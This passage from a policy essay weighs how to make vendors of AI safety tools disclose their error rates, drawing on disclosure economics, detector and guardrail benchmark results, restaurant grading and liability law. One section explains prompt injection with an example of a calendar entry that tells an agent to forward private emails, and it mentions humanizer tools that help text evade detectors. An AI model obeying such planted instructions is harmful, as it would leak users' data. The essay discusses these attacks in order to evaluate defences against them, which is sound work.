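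A published miss rate can help or hurt a vendor in an injury case, and staying silent doesn't keep existing test results out of court. A vendor that never tests has no results to hand over, which creates a bad incentive to avoid testing. But a jury might well consider it careless to sell an untested self-harm detection tool.

### Why suspicion should force vendors to publish

The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 how good products can disappear from a market when sellers know their quality and buyers don't. Suppose three tools are worth $30,000, $20,000 and $10,000 a year to a school, and cost their vendors $24,000, $16,000 and $5,000 to supply. If the school cannot tell them apart, it will pay no more than their average value, $20,000. The best vendor cannot cover its costs at that price and leaves. The average value of the remaining tools is $15,000, so the middle vendor leaves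 too, and the school can buy only the worst tool. Economists call this the "lemons problem", after the slang for a bad used car.

Two 1981 papers argued that good sellers can escape this trap by disclosing their quality, and that buyers' suspicion will then force nearly everyone else to do the same. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of a seller whose boxes can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet about the number in a box but may not lie about it. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even without competitors.

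Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide some of his data but cannot falsify it. The proof is short. A seller can always reveal everything, so it will give a vaguer report only if buyers then think at least as well of the product as they would if they knew the whole truth:

expected quality given the report ≥ expected quality given all the data

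This holds for every seller. But buyers who understand sellers' motives are right on average, so the two sides have the same average across all sellers. Since the left side is never smaller, the two sides must be equal for every seller, so no seller gains by hiding anything that matters to buyers.

Suppose four tools miss 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of real cases, and no vendor publishes its rate. Buyers assume each tool misses the average, 9.25%, so the vendors at 2% and 5% gain by publishing. The two unpublished rates now average 15%, so the vendor at 10% publishes as well. Only the vendor at 20% still doesn't publish, and buyers can infer that its tool has the highest miss rate.

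If this theory described the market for safety tools, a law against lying would be enough, without a law requiring disclosure. Grossman himself asked what a disclosure law adds when sellers already cannot lie.

### Whether this market meets the conditions

The theory assumes that buyers can check a disclosure at almost no cost, as they could by counting apples. But to check the self-harm tool's miss rate on randomly chosen messages, a buyer would have to label about 300,000 of them, and some contracts forbid customers from publishing what they find.

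The cost of a credible test can stop disclosure altogether. Suppose a vendor gains $8,000 for each percentage point by which buyers lower their estimate of its tool's miss rate. If a test costs $30,000, the three best vendors in the example still publish. At $50,000, the vendors with miss rates of 2% and 5% publish, but the one at 10% stays silent because it would gain only $40,000. At $100,000, nobody publishes, because even the best vendor would gain only $58,000. A small cost does much less harm. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) states that costs prevent full disclosure only if they outweigh its benefits.

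Buyers must also be able to compare error rates. A 2% miss rate on one vendor's test may be worse than a 5% rate on another's. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026), a study of AI-text detectors, found that error rates depend on what counts as AI text, for example whether it includes any text with AI involvement or only text with a high proportion of AI-written words. The error rates that large platforms report under EU law are similarly hard to compare. Sometimes the number doesn't describe the product a new customer would get. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark paper for a competing product, notes that a figure for the guardrail company Lakera came from Lakera's internal benchmark, with the model tuned for each customer.

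Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only some of the data. The seller may then report only its best results, and buyers assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A guardrail vendor that tests its product on 20 datasets could publish the best three. A sceptical buyer would discount those results, but only if they knew that the other 17 existed.

Buyers also can't always tell why a vendor hasn't published its error rates. A buyer of apples knows that the seller has counted them, but many vendors of safety tools may not know their error rates. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) cites a 1985 result by the economist Ronald Dye, who showed that sellers can keep hiding bad news if buyers think the sellers may not have the information. Workado had never tested its detector on marketing copy, so even if it had published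 nothing, a customer could not have concluded that it was hiding a bad result.

Finally, buyers have to assume the worst when a seller says nothing, and many don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game. One player could reveal or withhold private information, and another had to respond. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses. Buyers of safety tools get little such feedback, because a message the tool misses usually leaves no trace. They do see false alarms, so they may learn to be suspicious of a vendor that won't state its false positive rate.

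Both 1981 papers assume that sellers do not lie, and this assumption matters even more than buyers' suspicion. If one vendor honestly reports a 5% miss rate and another can falsely report 1% at little risk, the honest vendor loses sales by publishing. Weak penalties for exaggerating accuracy therefore also encourage silence, because an honest number helps a vendor less when buyers cannot trust published numbers.

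Grossman also suggested that when a product's quality is hard to check, the seller can guarantee against something the buyer can observe. A buyer may not be able to judge how well a car is built, but will notice when it breaks down. A school can count false alarms, so a vendor could promise to refund half the fee if fewer than 5 in 100 alerts are correct over a term. But the vendor could meet this promise by raising the alert threshold and missing more children. A guarantee about misses would be more valuable, but the school rarely learns of them.

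### Vendors' figures and independent tests

Recent tests suggest that made-up error rates may be less common than rates that are accurate on one dataset and far off on another. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested the AI detectors Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published research abstracts in four fields. They had a language model rewrite each abstract in three ways, one of which was to write a completely new abstract based on the article. They also ran all the texts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors.

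| | Vendor's own figure | Result on abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: AI text missed | 0.02% | about 2.7% of new abstracts; over 96% of all rewrites after the humanizer |
| GPTZero: AI text missed | 0.4% | about 15% of new abstracts; about 96% of all rewrites after the humanizer |
| Pangram: human text flagged | Near zero | None of 306 abstracts from 2013–2015 |
| GPTZero: human text flagged | 0.08% | None of 306 abstracts from 2013–2015 |

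Neither detector flagged any of the 306 older abstracts, which people must have written because they predate modern language models. This result is consistent with the vendors' claimed false positive rates, but 306 texts can rule out only rates above about 1%. Confirming GPTZero's 0.08% would take around 3,750 texts without an error.

The detectors flagged more of the abstracts from 2023 to 2025 than of the older ones. Pangram flagged 14.9% of these recent abstracts and GPTZero 8.9%, with far higher rates in theology and political science than in chemistry. Karr and colleagues call this inconsistent with the vendors' claims of false positive rates below 1%. That goes too far, because some of the scholars who wrote these abstracts may have used AI, as Karr and colleagues acknowledge. Neither detector flagged any of the older abstracts in theology or political science, so the usual style of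 those fields doesn't seem to be the cause. The catch rates are a more serious problem for the vendors, particularly for text that has been run through the humanizer, which any student can buy.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also found very low false positive rates on college application essays written before ChatGPT's release. But GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted its "mixed" labels and accepted less confident results. A college that treats "mixed" as proof of cheating will therefore wrongly accuse far more students than the advertised rate implies.

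The gap is wider for guardrails against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system will read. For example, an AI agent that manages a calendar might open an event whose description contains an instruction to forward private emails. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors for such attacks. Liu replayed the correct steps for tasks in two collections of agent tests, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and recorded what the agent's tools returned, which was harmless by construction. Liu then planted attacks, repeated the steps and labelled every output that changed. A third collection, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and code with inserted attacks. To compare the detectors fairly, Liu set each one's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless items in each collection.

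| Detector | Caught in BIPIA | Caught in AgentDojo | Caught in τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% |

A company that relied on BIPIA would choose PIGuard, and a 2025 comparison of nine guardrails used BIPIA to conclude that PIGuard works well. But PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA inputs. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged the harmless message "Password updated" and would have stopped about 60% of AgentDojo's tasks when there was no attack. If anything, Liu's catch rates are probably too high, because the attacks were fixed in advance and nobody adapted them to a particular detector.

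False positive rates were more consistent. A detector that raised many false alarms in AgentDojo usually did so in τ-bench too, though not necessarily on ordinary text. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails but 66.9% of τ-bench's harmless outputs. A vendor could honestly publish the first number and still badly mislead a customer building an agent.

Newer versions can have higher false positive rates. ProtectAI's second version flagged 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, compared with 3.5% for the first. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested eleven guardrails on legal contracts and also found that the second version's false positive rate was more than ten times the first's. None of the eleven was usable for that job, and none was clearly better than a simple list of suspicious phrases.

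These results make it harder to calculate what a vendor gains by inflating its accuracy figures, because a vendor can profit from a flattering test without inventing anything, and perhaps without realising how flattering the test is. PIGuard's 95.1% and the accuracy figure Workado advertised are both real results. The FTC can still act against such a claim, but would find it harder to obtain money for customers.

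### What restaurant hygiene grades achieved

The best-known evidence on mandatory disclosure comes from restaurants in Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. The county responded by requiring restaurants to display a card with the grade from their latest hygiene inspection, starting on 16 January 1998. Cities within the county adopted the rule at different times, and until a city did, its restaurants could choose whether to display the card.

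Jin and Leslie's 2003 study, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, examined hygiene grade cards using inspection records and tax data for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than one with a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%. Because inspectors might have become more generous, Jin and Leslie also checked hospital admissions for food-related illness, which fell 20%. The cards had almost as much effect where display was voluntary, perhaps because restaurants expected it to become compulsory.

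The 20% figure became influential. Nearly 30 places, including New York City, South Korea and the United Kingdom, later adopted restaurant grading. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found another explanation for the fall in illness. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, mostly from contaminated eggs, had hit Southern California in the mid-1990s and was ending just as the grade cards were introduced. In 1998 reported salmonella cases fell by about 20% in Los Angeles County and about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grading.

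Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to southern California without Los Angeles, as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998. None had, but the method still estimated a fall of about 24%, compared with 27% for Los Angeles. Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the fall in Los Angeles was pronounced compared with central and northern California, but accepted that it was not statistically significant compared with the rest of the south. The comparison with the south is more important because the outbreak was there, and it leaves little reason to believe the 20% figure.

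Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so there is still evidence that customers and restaurants responded to the cards, but not that fewer people became ill. They also describe mixed results elsewhere. Grades for nursing homes had a minimal effect on patients' choices, and publishing results for heart surgery made things worse overall because of how hospitals selected patients. A vendor that had to publish its error rates on real customers' data might similarly turn away schools with many second-language writers.

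Restaurant grades also had advantages that vendors' error rates lack. Government inspectors applied the same test to every restaurant, and customers saw the result at the door. A miss rate that each vendor measures in its own way and publishes in a technical note would probably have much less effect.

### Stricter use of existing law

In its comments on the FTC's 2026 proposal, ZwillGen said the existing requirement to have evidence for a claim was enough. The best argument for this view is that this requirement applies only to vendors that make claims and can cover any product without a new statute. The FTC could also increase the cost of a first offence by sending vendors penalty notices.

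The main objection is that the rule doesn't address vendors that publish no error rates, and it catches few offenders. If the chance of being caught is 10%, getting caught would have to cost the vendor in the example more than $5.6 million in total to make inflating its accuracy unprofitable. If the FTC punished vendors that severely over published numbers, careful vendors might stop publishing them and switch to vague praise.

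### Mandatory error reports

During the Workado case, the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the FTC to have the company disclose the detector's efficacy on its website. A general rule could go further and require every vendor to report both error rates on a standard test, as sellers of home insulation must disclose a standard measurement. Buyers could then compare products without having to guess why one vendor had published nothing.

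The objection to a standard test is that vendors would train their tools to pass it. PIGuard's results suggest how badly that could mislead buyers, and Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think current benchmarks are too flawed for mandatory reporting. Liu recommends testing a detector on the kind of data the customer's agent will handle, reporting the catch rate at a low false positive rate, and checking what the detector was trained on. These steps would help, but testing on each customer's own data would again produce numbers that other buyers cannot easily compare. A workable rule might standardise the definitions and reporting format but let the test data vary by use.

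### Independent testing and certification

The Electronic Privacy Information Center asked for independent testing of Workado's detector. A tester with no product to sell has less reason to choose flattering data. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) point out in *BELLS-O* that an earlier comparison of 24 guardrails came from a guardrail vendor, whose own products topped most of its categories. They don't sell guardrails themselves, and their benchmark covers 33 systems from 17 developers. The best systems caught 93% to 96% of harmful content with few false alarms, but the test excluded borderline content, so customers should expect worse results.

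Sharing tests also saves money. If ten vendors split the cost of a $100,000 test set, each would pay $10,000, and the three best vendors in the earlier example would publish their error rates voluntarily. The strongest argument for independent testing is that it lowers the cost of honest reporting without forcing vendors to do anything.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed that private bodies certify AI developers under state supervision. An early version of the bill offered certified developers some protection from injury claims. The main objection to such schemes is that vendors usually choose and pay the certifier, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Evolv, for example, had a test report that was supposedly independent. Certificates also go out of date when products change, so one for ProtectAI's first version would have been a poor guide to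 its second.

### Protection from lawsuits

Some vendors may not publish their miss rates because they fear the figures will be used against them. The main federal proposal to reward disclosure with legal protection is the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025. It would protect an AI developer from civil liability for its product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client.

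To qualify, the developer would have to publish a document describing the product's training data, test methods, performance and limitations. It would also have to publish the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, apart from trade secrets unrelated to safety, and tell professionals about known failures. It would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure, and could lose its protection if a late update caused harm. The protection would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

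The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis (2025) argues that this is not blanket immunity, because developers must disclose enough for professionals to make informed choices. This is the best argument for limited immunity, since a psychologist who knows that a tool misses 5% of self-harm messages can add other checks, and the vendor can report that rate without fearing liability.

But the bill would require only that vendors disclose performance, however poor. A vendor that published a 40% miss rate would get the same protection as one that published 2%, and an injured patient could be left with a claim only against the psychologist. The performance metrics must be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, but the bill doesn't mention false positive or false negative rates. If the whole industry reports flattering averages, those might be enough. A developer might also keep its protection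 after a careless but honest mistake in the figures, since the exceptions require at least recklessness.

S. 2081 would do little for most safety products because their users, such as social networks that use moderation tools or college lecturers who use AI-text detectors, are not licensed professionals serving clients. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee, and the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

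### Insurance

An insurer that pays for a tool's failures has its own reason to find out how often it fails. Suppose the vendor reports that the self-harm tool misses 5% of cases, or 600 messages a year, and one miss in 10,000 leads to a $500,000 claim. The expected cost is $30,000 a year. If the tool really misses 10%, the expected cost is $60,000, and an insurer that accepted the vendor's figure without checking would lose money. Premiums based on a proper test would make a good tool cheaper to sell, even if schools don't understand error rates.

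In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies through the Lloyd's insurance market that can pay out when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits.

The main objection is that insurers price only the losses they might have to pay for. A wrongly flagged student can seldom recover anything from the vendor, so false positives would barely affect the premium, and an insurer might even encourage the vendor to flag more students. Insurers also have few past claims from which to estimate the risk, and some American insurers have responded by trying to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Even an insurer that measured both error rates accurately would have no duty to publish them, and might prefer to keep them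 from its competitors.
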